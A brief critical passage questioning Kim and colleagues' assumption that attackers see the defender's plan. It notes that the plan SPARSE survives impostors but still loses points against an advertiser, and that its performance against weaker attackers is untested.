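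Kim and colleagues assume that attackers can observe the defender's plan. They defend this as a conservative assumption, arguing that a plan that survives partial leaks will probably survive milder conditions. That may well be true, but a plan can survive without doing nearly as well as possible. SPARSE survives 177 impostors of either type and still gives up 87.7 points against an advertiser. Kim and colleagues leave open how well their plans would perform against weaker and more realistic attackers, so nobody yet knows how much performance the caution would sacrifice.
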